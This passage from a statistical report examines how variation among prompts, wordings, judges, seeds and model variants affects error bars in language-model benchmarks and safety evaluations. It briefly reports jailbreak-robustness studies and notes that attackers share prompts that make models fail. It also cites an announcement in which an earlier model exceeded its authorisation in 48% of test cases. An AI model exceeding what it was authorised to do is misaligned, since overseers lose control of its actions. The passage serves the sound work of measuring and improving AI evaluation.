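| From its own data only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| One shared value for the suite | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Partial pooling | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Full sharing is slightly better than a separate estimate for the small benchmark and much worse for the large one. Partial pooling is at least as good as either in both cases. If the suite's average ρ is 0.5 and a benchmark's own estimate is 0.8, partial pooling gives 0.62 with 33 tasks and 0.76 with 307. But partial pooling requires an estimate of how much ρ varies across the suite. Two or three benchmarks provide little information about that, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

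## Can prompts and model variants be treated as the hidden subpopulations?

So far, the hidden subpopulations have been kinds of item. But results also depend on the wording of the instructions, the sampling settings, the judge, and the version of the model. Most evaluations use only one of each, so a single lucky or unlucky choice affects every item.

A mixture model could treat the possible prompt wordings or model versions as its subpopulations. This works only if the data include many of them and the evaluator knows which attempts used the same wording or version. Otherwise it is better to test more wordings or to report each version separately.

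### Items crossed with wordings

In a crossed design, the evaluator runs every item under every wording. With N items, V wordings and K attempts at each combination, the variance of the overall pass rate is:

variance = A/N + B/V + C/(NV) + D/(NVK)

| Component | Source of the variation | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Some items are harder than others under every wording | 0.14 |
| B | Some wordings raise or lower the pass rate across all items | 0.0009 |
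| C | A wording helps on some items and hurts on others | 0.03 |
| D | The same item and wording give different results on different attempts | 0.0791 |

The formula treats items and wordings as random samples from larger populations. The example has a pass rate of 50%, so the four components add up to p(1 − p) = 0.25. The value of B corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 points in pass rates across wordings.

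More items reduce every term except B/V. With a single wording, the standard error can't fall below 3 points even with unlimited items. The table compares four ways to spend 1,000 attempts:

| Items | Wordings | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 per item | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 per item and wording | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 per item | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 10, each on a random 100 items | 1 per item | 1.8 points |

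The last design gives each item only one wording, so it isn't crossed. It needs no more attempts than the third design and nearly halves the standard error. The analysis is also easy, because the ten wordings give ten independent pass rates and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √10.

An evaluator who uses one wording and computes the error bar from item averages leaves out B, because the data contain no differences between wordings. In the example, with one attempt per item, a 95% interval computed this way would contain the pass rate for the wider population of items and wordings 91% of the time with 100 items, 64% with 1,000 and 25% with 10,000. Coverage falls because the interval narrows around the pass rate for that one wording. If a product always uses that wording, leaving out B is correct.

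### How much wordings and judges matter

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same decline in coverage on real data from 4,676 matches in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Three language models judged each match under five wordings of the instructions. Messing checked how often a 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the average over all 15 combinations. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. When the intervals accounted for the variance between judges and wordings, coverage stayed at 95% or above. With many matches, these intervals were wider than this test required because they also allowed for judges and wordings that weren't among those tested.

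Which source of variation is largest depends on the evaluation. On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular items for another 16.7%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) points out that when a judge favours particular models, the resulting variance shrinks only with the number of judges, so adding items can't replace adding judges.

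On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, items accounted for about 80% of the variance and all the terms involving wordings accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy under four wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter and so led to many cut-off responses. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the wordings' share to 70%. The size of B therefore depends heavily on which wordings the evaluator accepts as equivalent, and fitting a statistical model can't settle that.

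In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the wording, spacing and spelling of benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, and found that such changes could account for up to half of a model's variance. This seems to contradict the MMLU result, but they measured the variance of single answers, while Messing measured the variance of an average. In the worked example, 44% of the variance of single answers occurs within items (B, C and D together), but most of it averages out over many items. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version of a question only once, so their figure includes ordinary run-to-run noise, and they call it an upper bound.

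The effect of prompt changes on average scores varies by model and type of change. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the best and worst paraphrases differed by 0.44 points on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For typos and other word-level changes, the gaps were 6.49 and 9.32 points. Evaluators should include typos if they expect users to make them, but don't need to when testing a fixed, carefully edited prompt.

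Comparing two models on the same wording cancels any effect the wording has on both, but not an effect on only one of them. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, treating the scaffolds that run the models as wordings. Models' scores shifted relative to one another from scaffold to scaffold with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This variation shifts the gap between two models tested on one scaffold with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, however many tasks they attempt. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Intervals that also included variation between tasks and scaffolds separated none.

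### Training seeds

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights or the order of the examples depend on a random seed. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. They report that scores generally varied much less between seeds than the 95% interval for sampling items would suggest. But they compare one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. The standard deviation between seeds was larger than one standard error from sampling items on five of the 14 tests. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 0.57 points and the standard error was 0.37, although these models scored barely above guessing. On COPA, which has only 100 items, the standard deviation was 2.15 points and the standard error was 4.2.

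Fine-tuning can add more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about twice as much variation as the ±3.4 points expected from sampling 1,000 items. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five small Llama models fine-tuned identically except for the seed had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compare how often 150 models failed to refuse. They attribute 49% of the variance to the training data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed used after pretraining.

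Variation between training seeds matters for claims about a training method, such as "this data makes models safer". For such a claim, each training run is one observation, however many items the evaluator uses. The variation doesn't matter to someone who will use one released model, because that model's seed is already fixed.

### Four variants, two error bars

Suppose an evaluator tests four variants of a model on 1,000 items each, using different items for each variant and one attempt per item. The variants pass 60%, 70%, 50% and 60% of their items. Pooling the results gives 2,400 passes in 4,000 attempts, or 60%, and the binomial formula gives a 95% interval of ±1.5 percentage points.

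The evaluator could instead treat the variants as a random sample of four. Their pass rates have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so the standard error of the average is 8.2/√4 = 4.1. Because four values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the multiplier is 3.18 (from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96, and the interval is ±13 points. The intraclass correlation (ρ) among attempts on the same variant is only 0.027, but with 1,000 attempts per variant, the variance of the average is about 28 times what it would be if all attempts were independent (the design effect).

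Both intervals are correct answers to different questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the average pass rate of these four variants? | 60% ± 1.5 |
| How often does the second variant pass? | 70% ± 2.8 |
| What will users see if 70% of requests go to the third variant and 10% to each of the others? | 54% ± 2.2 |
| What is the average pass rate of all the variants this process could produce? | 60% ± 13 |
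| What will the next variant score on 1,000 new items? | 60% ± 29 |

The third question involves a mixture, but the evaluator knows the mixing proportions and can take a weighted average. The first answer assumes that each variant was given different items. If all four variants had answered the same 1,000 items, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two variants' results, the interval for generalized accuracy would be ±2.4.

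The last two answers require the variants to be something like a random sample. Four training runs with different seeds would qualify, but an older release, the newest release, a fine-tuned copy and a compressed copy would not, because an evaluator chose them and they represent no obvious population. For these four, an interval of ±13 points would look cautious but wouldn't describe anything, so the evaluator should report four separate results.

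*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade essays and other texts, describes the same choice. In its simulated data, treating three grading models as the only ones of interest, instead of as a sample, raises a measure of reliability from 0.93 to 0.98, even though the ratings are the same. The higher figure is valid only for claims about those three models.

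When a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best score, luck tends to inflate that score. A mixture model fitted to the published score can't correct this, because the other scores are missing. Messing cites evidence that 27 private variants of Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before its launch, with only the top score published. Chatbot Arena uses Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of matches. Messing projects that, with 3,464 votes per model, reporting the best of 27 scores would add about 10 Elo points by luck alone if people vote, and 41 if one language model judges with one wording. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the 41-point gain to 7.

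### Why four variants can't support a mixture

The four pass rates fit a mixture of three subpopulations at 50%, 60% and 70%. They also fit a single smooth curve, and there is no good way to choose between them. Even with 1,000 attempts per variant, only four variants provide information about the mixing proportions. If a fifth of all variants belonged to a much worse subpopulation, a random sample of four would miss it 41% of the time.

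Benchmarks usually have the opposite problem, with many items and few attempts at each. Ten times as many attempts on the same four variants would leave the interval at about ±13 points. Testing six more variants with the same spread would narrow it to about ±6.

Even the amount of variation is hard to estimate from so few units. If variants' pass rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 5 to 30 points. Similarly, in Kishore's simulated example, the variance between four wordings is estimated at 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which are easy to write. Usable models are harder to find, so the tutorial suggests treating them as fixed if necessary and limiting the claim to the models tested.

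### When there are a hundred prompts

With enough prompts, modelling their distribution becomes practical. Tironi and colleagues applied their beta mixture method to prompt templates instead of tasks. The data contain complete results for 100 templates on each MMLU subject and for 136 to 265 templates on each task from the BIG-Bench Hard and LMentry benchmarks. The researchers used each method to estimate the distribution of all the templates' scores from a small sample of the results.

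They compared the mixture with two item response methods. One estimates an effect for each template and question from the results alone. The other also uses features of the templates and questions, such as numerical representations of their meaning. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and actual distributions, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Results observed | Beta mixture | Item response | Item response with features |
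|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | 3.68 | 8.53 | 5.90 |
| MMLU | 1,500 | 1.49 | 3.11 | 1.05 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 300 | 5.25 | 8.67 | 3.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,500 | 2.60 | 4.76 | 2.06 |
| LMentry | 300 | 6.58 | 8.91 | 5.51 |
| LMentry | 1,500 | 3.20 | 4.84 | 5.08 |

The mixture was better than the plain item response method at every sample size. The method with features was better than the mixture on BIG-Bench Hard at every sample size, on MMLU with 900 or more results, and on LMentry only with 300. So using recorded information about the prompts often helped more than modelling unexplained variation flexibly.

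With 300 results, MMLU's 100 templates get about three each, which is too few to determine even two beta distributions. The mixture is then in effect one smooth curve, so its good result there doesn't show that the prompts form distinct groups. On LMentry, 300 results are little more than one per template, so they give very little information about the spread, and one might expect features to help here.

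The method also ignores that some questions are hard under every template, as Tironi and colleagues acknowledge. That may matter little for estimating how much templates differ, but an interval for the overall pass rate must also account for the variation between questions (A in the crossed formula). The experiment doesn't test such intervals.

### Grouping similar test prompts

"Prompt" can also mean the test question itself, which this report calls an item. Test prompts may be so similar that they amount to repeated versions of one item. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, 2024) reports that model performance is correlated across test prompts, partly because the prompts have similar meanings, and that accounting for this correlation can change model rankings.

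In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) try to recover these groups without labels. Their method converts each test prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts with similar embeddings. Their model gives all prompts in a group the same success probability. The number of groups is unknown, so the model averages over many possible numbers, giving more weight to those that fit the results. The overall pass rate is the equally weighted average of the groups' success probabilities.

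The researchers tested two models of 2.8 billion parameters on four security benchmarks, with 25 attempts per prompt. The method's errors in predicting held-out results were 4% to 73% lower than those of simpler methods. However, the researchers had spread each known group of prompts across the training and test data, so the method could usually learn from prompts closely related to the held-out ones. It might do worse on a new kind of prompt.

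They estimate that standard methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The corrected intervals were often narrower than the ordinary ones, although having fewer independent prompts would normally widen them. For one language model and benchmark, the ordinary interval ran from 22% to 40% and the corrected one from 24% to 28%. The corrected intervals were probably narrower because the statistical model treats the groups in the benchmark as the only groups of interest. It allows for uncertainty about each group's success probability and about the number of groups, but not for the chance that another benchmark would have different groups. For generalized accuracy, an evaluator should compute the standard error from the differences between groups.

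Equal weighting also changes what the pass rate means. In the same example, the rate fell from 31% to 26% because large groups of similar prompts counted for less. Equal weighting is sensible if the benchmark just happens to include many versions of one attack, but not if users send that kind of prompt more often.

### Recorded and unrecorded variation

A recorded cause of variation, such as temperature, belongs in the regression or in separate estimates. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped between runs 7.8% of the time at a temperature of zero and 19.4% at a temperature of one. An analyst who pooled the two settings and fitted a mixture would be estimating groups already recorded in the log files.

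A single regression coefficient for compression may hide differences between models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight small models with compressed versions that store each weight in 4 bits. The average rate at which the models refused safe requests rose only from 18.6% to 19.1% with compression. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 for another. A regression with one term for compression would estimate almost no effect. It needs a separate compression effect for each model, and anyone deploying a compressed model should test that version.

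A mixture is more useful when the cause is unknown but the evaluator knows which attempts belong together. Suppose the evaluator in the four-variant example had lost the variant labels and had only 4,000 passes and fails. A mixture would then give the same likelihood as the binomial, because each item has a single result, and the interval would be ±1.5 points. If the results were still labelled A to D, the evaluator could calculate the ±13 interval without knowing what the letters meant. Saving the date, server session and software version of every run is therefore worthwhile, even if nobody expects them to matter. With dozens of such groups, a mixture or a beta-binomial could describe how their pass rates vary.

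The analyst also has to specify which results share a condition. If each combination of item and wording is entered as a separate observation, Mixture Link treats the results as independent, as it does when several language models answer the same items. In the crossed design with 100 items and 10 wordings, it would then give a standard error of about 1.6 points instead of the correct 4.0.

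## What does hidden variation mean for safety evaluations with rare failures?

Safety evaluations often end with no failures. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 test prompts ten times each, and the model responds safely all 1,000 times. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. How much higher it could be depends on how much the failure rate varies between prompts, which the evaluator can't estimate from results with no failures.

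### Upper bounds from a clean record

If all 1,000 attempts are independent and each fails with probability f, the chance of no failures is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when f is 0.30%, so 0.30% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n independent attempts with no failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for the warning that seeing no events doesn't show that there is no risk.

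If each prompt instead gives the same result every time, ten attempts on it reveal no more than one. Then n is 100 and the bound is 3.0%. Intermediate values of the intraclass correlation (ρ) give bounds in between. These assume that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution:

| ρ | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.74 | 1.6% |
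| 1 | 3.0% |

The bound also depends on the shape of the distribution. If some prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, ρ is also about 0.5, but the bound is 1.5% instead of 1.0%.

The evaluator can't determine from the data which row to use. If the failure rate is zero, a clean record is certain whatever ρ is, so every value of ρ fits the data perfectly. The usual error bars don't help either, because the standard error is zero and, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out, so is the width of an ordinary bootstrap interval.

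A Bayesian analysis will produce an answer, but it comes from the prior. Suppose an evaluator considers ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 equally likely and every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. After the clean record, the probability that ρ = 1 rises to 91%. This apparent evidence of variation among prompts arises because the prior gives weight to high failure rates, at which a clean record is more likely if ρ = 1 than if ρ = 0. If the prior allows only failure rates up to 0.1%, the probability rises to just 60%.

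An evaluator who uses Mixture Link can make this choice without noticing. With mixing proportions of 0.2 and 0.8 and an overall failure rate of 1%, the smaller subpopulation can fail at most 5% of the time, since a higher rate would push the average above 1%. This limits ρ to about 0.02 or less. Even with κ near zero, where the model allows the most variation, the upper bound from the clean record is 0.31%, almost the same as with no variation. Mixture Link can represent concentrated failures only if one subpopulation is about as rare as the failures, and a clean record can't show whether such a subpopulation exists.

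### What to report when nothing fails

An evaluator can avoid guessing ρ by reporting two bounds. The 0.30% bound holds for the average failure rate on these 100 prompts, however much the prompts differ, as long as repeated attempts on each prompt are independent. For a given average, observing no failures is most likely when all prompts have the same failure probability, so differences among them only make the bound more conservative.

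If the 100 prompts are a random sample from the wider population of prompts, the 3.0% bound holds for that population, again however much its prompts differ. This is because at most 3.0% of prompts in the population would fail at least once in ten attempts, and the average failure rate can't be higher than that share.

The report could therefore read: "We observed no failures in 1,000 attempts (100 prompts, ten attempts each). With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 0.3% on these prompts and below 3% on the population we sampled them from." An evaluator who prefers an intermediate figure should state the assumed ρ and its source, such as an earlier version of the model that failed on similar prompts. The median ρ of 0.74 from programming problems is a poor substitute, because rare safety failures may not cluster in the same way.

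Running 1,000 different prompts once each would have been better for this purpose. If none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate in the wider population would have been 0.3%, with no assumption about ρ.

### One failure rate, two kinds of model

When failures do occur, their average rate can hide how they are distributed. Suppose every prompt makes model A fail 1% of the time. For model B, 2% of prompts cause a failure half the time and the rest never do. Both models have an overall failure rate of 1%, but the chance of seeing at least one failure depends on how people use them:

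| Use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different prompts, once each | 63% | 63% |
| One randomly chosen prompt, 100 times | 63% | 2% |
| The model's most vulnerable prompt, 10 times | 10% | 99.9% |

Model B looks much safer to someone who repeats an arbitrary request, but much less safe to someone who has found one of its weak points.

Model B is also more likely to pass a test it should fail. In the evaluation with 100 prompts and ten attempts each, model A would show no failures about once in 23,000 evaluations. Model B would show none 13% of the time, usually because the sample included no vulnerable prompts. An evaluator who then reported a failure rate below 0.3% for the wider population would understate it by a factor of more than three. With 1,000 different prompts, each tried once, model B would show no failures as rarely as model A.

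Repeated attempts still help distinguish the two models, because the chance that two attempts on the same prompt both fail is 0.01% for model A and 0.5% for model B.

### Is the variation a nuisance or the finding?

Mixture Link's regression describes only the overall failure rate and treats differences among prompts as a nuisance. That suits a developer who expects a million varied requests, because either model will fail about 10,000 times. If each failure does similar harm and the harms add up, the mean is the right basis for a decision. A developer who wants to know whether a new safeguard reduces failures overall also needs one coefficient for the mean, not one for each hidden group.

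It is also hard to learn about hidden groups when failures are rare. In an evaluation of model B with 100 prompts, about two prompts would account for all the failures. Two vulnerable prompts out of 100 are consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so any estimate of the mixing proportions would be very rough.

The opposite view is that a safety evaluation should aim to find the vulnerable group. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that average accuracy can't distinguish an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks from one that fails on different tasks in each run. Developers can correct failures on an identifiable set of tasks, but they have nothing specific to work on when failures are unpredictable. In a study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times. They recommend reporting the variance for each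 task and the worst outcomes as well as the average.

By that argument, model B is easier to repair, but only if somebody finds its vulnerable prompts before a malicious user does. People who want a model to misbehave don't choose prompts at random, and they can share the ones that work, so the expected number of failures in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk.

The mean failure rate is therefore enough for accidental failures spread over ordinary traffic, but for deliberate misuse, evaluators need to look at the prompts most likely to cause failures. They rarely need a mixture model to find these prompts. It is simpler to list each prompt that failed at least once, with its number of failures, and then read the prompts to look for a common cause. Mixture Link is particularly unsuited to finding them because its subpopulations' failure probabilities change whenever the overall rate does.

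### When a threshold lies inside one interval and not the other

Developers also run safety evaluations to check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the report it published with the model, Anthropic describes one such test on 45 of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model would cross the threshold by solving more than half of them, averaged over ten trials. It solved 21.24 on average, or 47.2%, and Anthropic reports it as below the threshold, without an interval. (The average can't come from exactly ten complete trials, which would give a whole number of tenths.)

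The interval depends on ρ, which the card doesn't give. With ten trials and a ρ of 0.74, as on the LeetCode problems, the formulas for the same items and for new items give:

| Target | 95% interval | Position relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| These 45 problems (benchmark accuracy) | 44.8% to 49.6% | Entirely below |
| Problems like these (generalized accuracy) | 34% to 60% | On both sides |

Read literally, Anthropic's rule concerns these 45 problems, and the model probably falls short, though even this interval would cross the threshold if ρ were below about 0.63. But the stated purpose is to find out whether the model can reliably complete most tasks that would take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. The result is inconclusive for that wider population of tasks.

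More trials would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would narrow the wider interval only from ±12.8 points to ±12.5. Anthropic would need more than 900 problems to bring the upper limit below 50% with the same average score. When that many aren't available, the decision depends on which error is worse. Before concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an evaluator should want the upper limit for generalized accuracy to be below the threshold. If the interval crosses the threshold, the cautious course is to say that the test hasn't ruled the ability out and to rely on other evidence.

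Little depended on this result, because Anthropic had already adopted the safeguards linked to this threshold. Its judgement about the next threshold, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Eleven said at first that the model was unlikely to manage this within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic then contacted the other five, who clarified or revised their answers, and reports the result as 0 of 16. Even if the 16 were a random sample of staff, the upper bound would be 17%. And if Anthropic followed up only with those five, the follow-up could only lower the count.

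### Novices in a biology laboratory

In some safety studies, the units that differ are people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with the internet alone or with language models as well. Everyone had the same five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence.

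Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial found no significant difference, but it couldn't rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the low rates they observed, they estimated about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

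To get more from the data, they fitted four Bayesian regressions to the results of all five tasks after the trial. Two of the models gave everyone in the same group the same chance of success on a given task. The other two added a random term for each person's skill. Within each pair, one model estimated the effect of AI help separately for each task, and the other partially pooled the tasks. The researchers chose between them by expected log predictive density (ELPD), estimated by leave-one-out cross-validation:

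| Model | ELPD (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Individual skill, tasks partially pooled | −309.0 |
| Individual skill, tasks separate | −310.8 |
| No individual skill, tasks partially pooled | −362.7 |
| No individual skill, tasks separate | −364.9 |

Adding individual skill improved the score by 54, or about 7% more probability for a typical result. Partial pooling improved it by only about 2. The data therefore clearly support a model in which people differ, but provide little evidence on whether to pool the tasks. Hong and colleagues chose the model with both.

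Some of the variation that the model attributes to skill may have other causes. Participants had to succeed at one task before they could attempt another, which makes their results on the two tasks correlated. The main analysis also includes 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, and counts them as not completing the work. Excluding them reduces the improvement from 54 to 36, a larger drop than the smaller sample would explain. The researchers had recorded who these 25 people were, so a term for attendance could have accounted for part of the variation.

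For the core tasks, the chosen model estimates that language models multiplied the success rate by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a similar new task, the estimate is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues conclude that an average effect above 2.6 is unlikely. All four statistical models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring, but the interval for a new task depends on how much the effect varies between tasks. Five tasks provide little information about that variation, so the prior influences the interval considerably, as it would with four model variants.

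An average effect could also hide a large effect among a few capable people, who may matter most for misuse. Hong and colleagues checked whether the effect varied between people on the cell culture task, the only one of the later tasks with enough successes. They found no sign that it depended on reasoning ability or on earlier experience with biology or language models. But with about 75 people in each group, they could have detected only large differences.

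### What evaluators report in practice

Published guidance covers repeated attempts better than rare failures. *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for independent evaluators, recommends several trials per item, a standard error or interval with every result, and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But it excludes tests of safeguards and of a model's tendency to behave badly, the evaluations most likely to end with few or no failures.

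Unlike many reports, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the number of trials. The company ran 30 for each of its automated tests of autonomous AI research and in most cases reports the highest score. This is deliberately cautious for a test of dangerous ability, because one success shows that the model can do the task. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of trials and doesn't show how typical the best result was. On one virology test, the best of five scores was 0.79 against a threshold of 0.8, while two earlier models had scored 0.845 and 0.89. Without the other four scores, readers can't tell whether the new model is weaker or was less lucky.

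The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from February 2026, has a more informative format. In its audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic plots how often each score from 1 to 10 occurred, using a logarithmic scale that keeps very rare scores visible. Readers can see whether a slightly worrying average comes from many mediocre results or a few very bad ones. For Cybench, a set of security challenges, the card gives both the average success rate, 90%, and the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in 30 trials, 100%.

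A percentage alone is much harder to interpret. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds what it was authorised to do. An earlier model did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The improvement is clearly large, but the announcement doesn't give the number of cases. With 20 independent cases the upper bound would be 14%, and with 1,000 it would be 0.3%.

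Some researchers report upper bounds on the failure rate, but they vary in how carefully they consider which results are independent. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 combinations of prompt and language model for a system that turns written requirements into engineering models. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.5%, calculated as if all 604 results were independent. If each prompt went to all four language models, there were only 151 prompts, and the bound that allows for any correlation between language models is 2.0%.

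*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) handles the same problem by reporting one result per text sequence, because repeated attempts to extract the same sequence are correlated. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, tried about 180 prompts once each. For a model with no failures in one category, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 2.1%, which is suitable for the wider population of prompts because each prompt counts only once.

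When some failures occur, resampling whole prompts serves the same purpose. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) does this for comparisons based on 750 runs of 50 prompts, and finds noticeably wider intervals than the Wilson formula gives for individual observations.

Studies that repeat safety prompts many times need this correction most. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and compared results from three attempts per prompt with results from many more. Models with similar scores in the short test could have substantially different failure rates in the longer one. Broadwater treats attempts as independent and acknowledges that this may understate the uncertainty if server conditions make their results correlated. Differences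 among prompts are probably a bigger problem, because Broadwater intends the estimates to apply beyond the prompts tested.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which uses the same approach, reports that estimated failure probabilities start near zero and stabilise only after a moderate number of attempts. A true average shouldn't rise like this, because the first attempt on a prompt is as likely to fail as the fiftieth. The rise could be chance, since a few attempts often miss a rare failure, or the plotted quantity may be closer to the share of prompts that have failed at least once, which can only grow with more attempts. Evaluators should report the average failure rate, which predicts how many failures to expect in ordinary use, separately from the share of prompts that ever fail, which shows how many weak points a persistent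 user could find.
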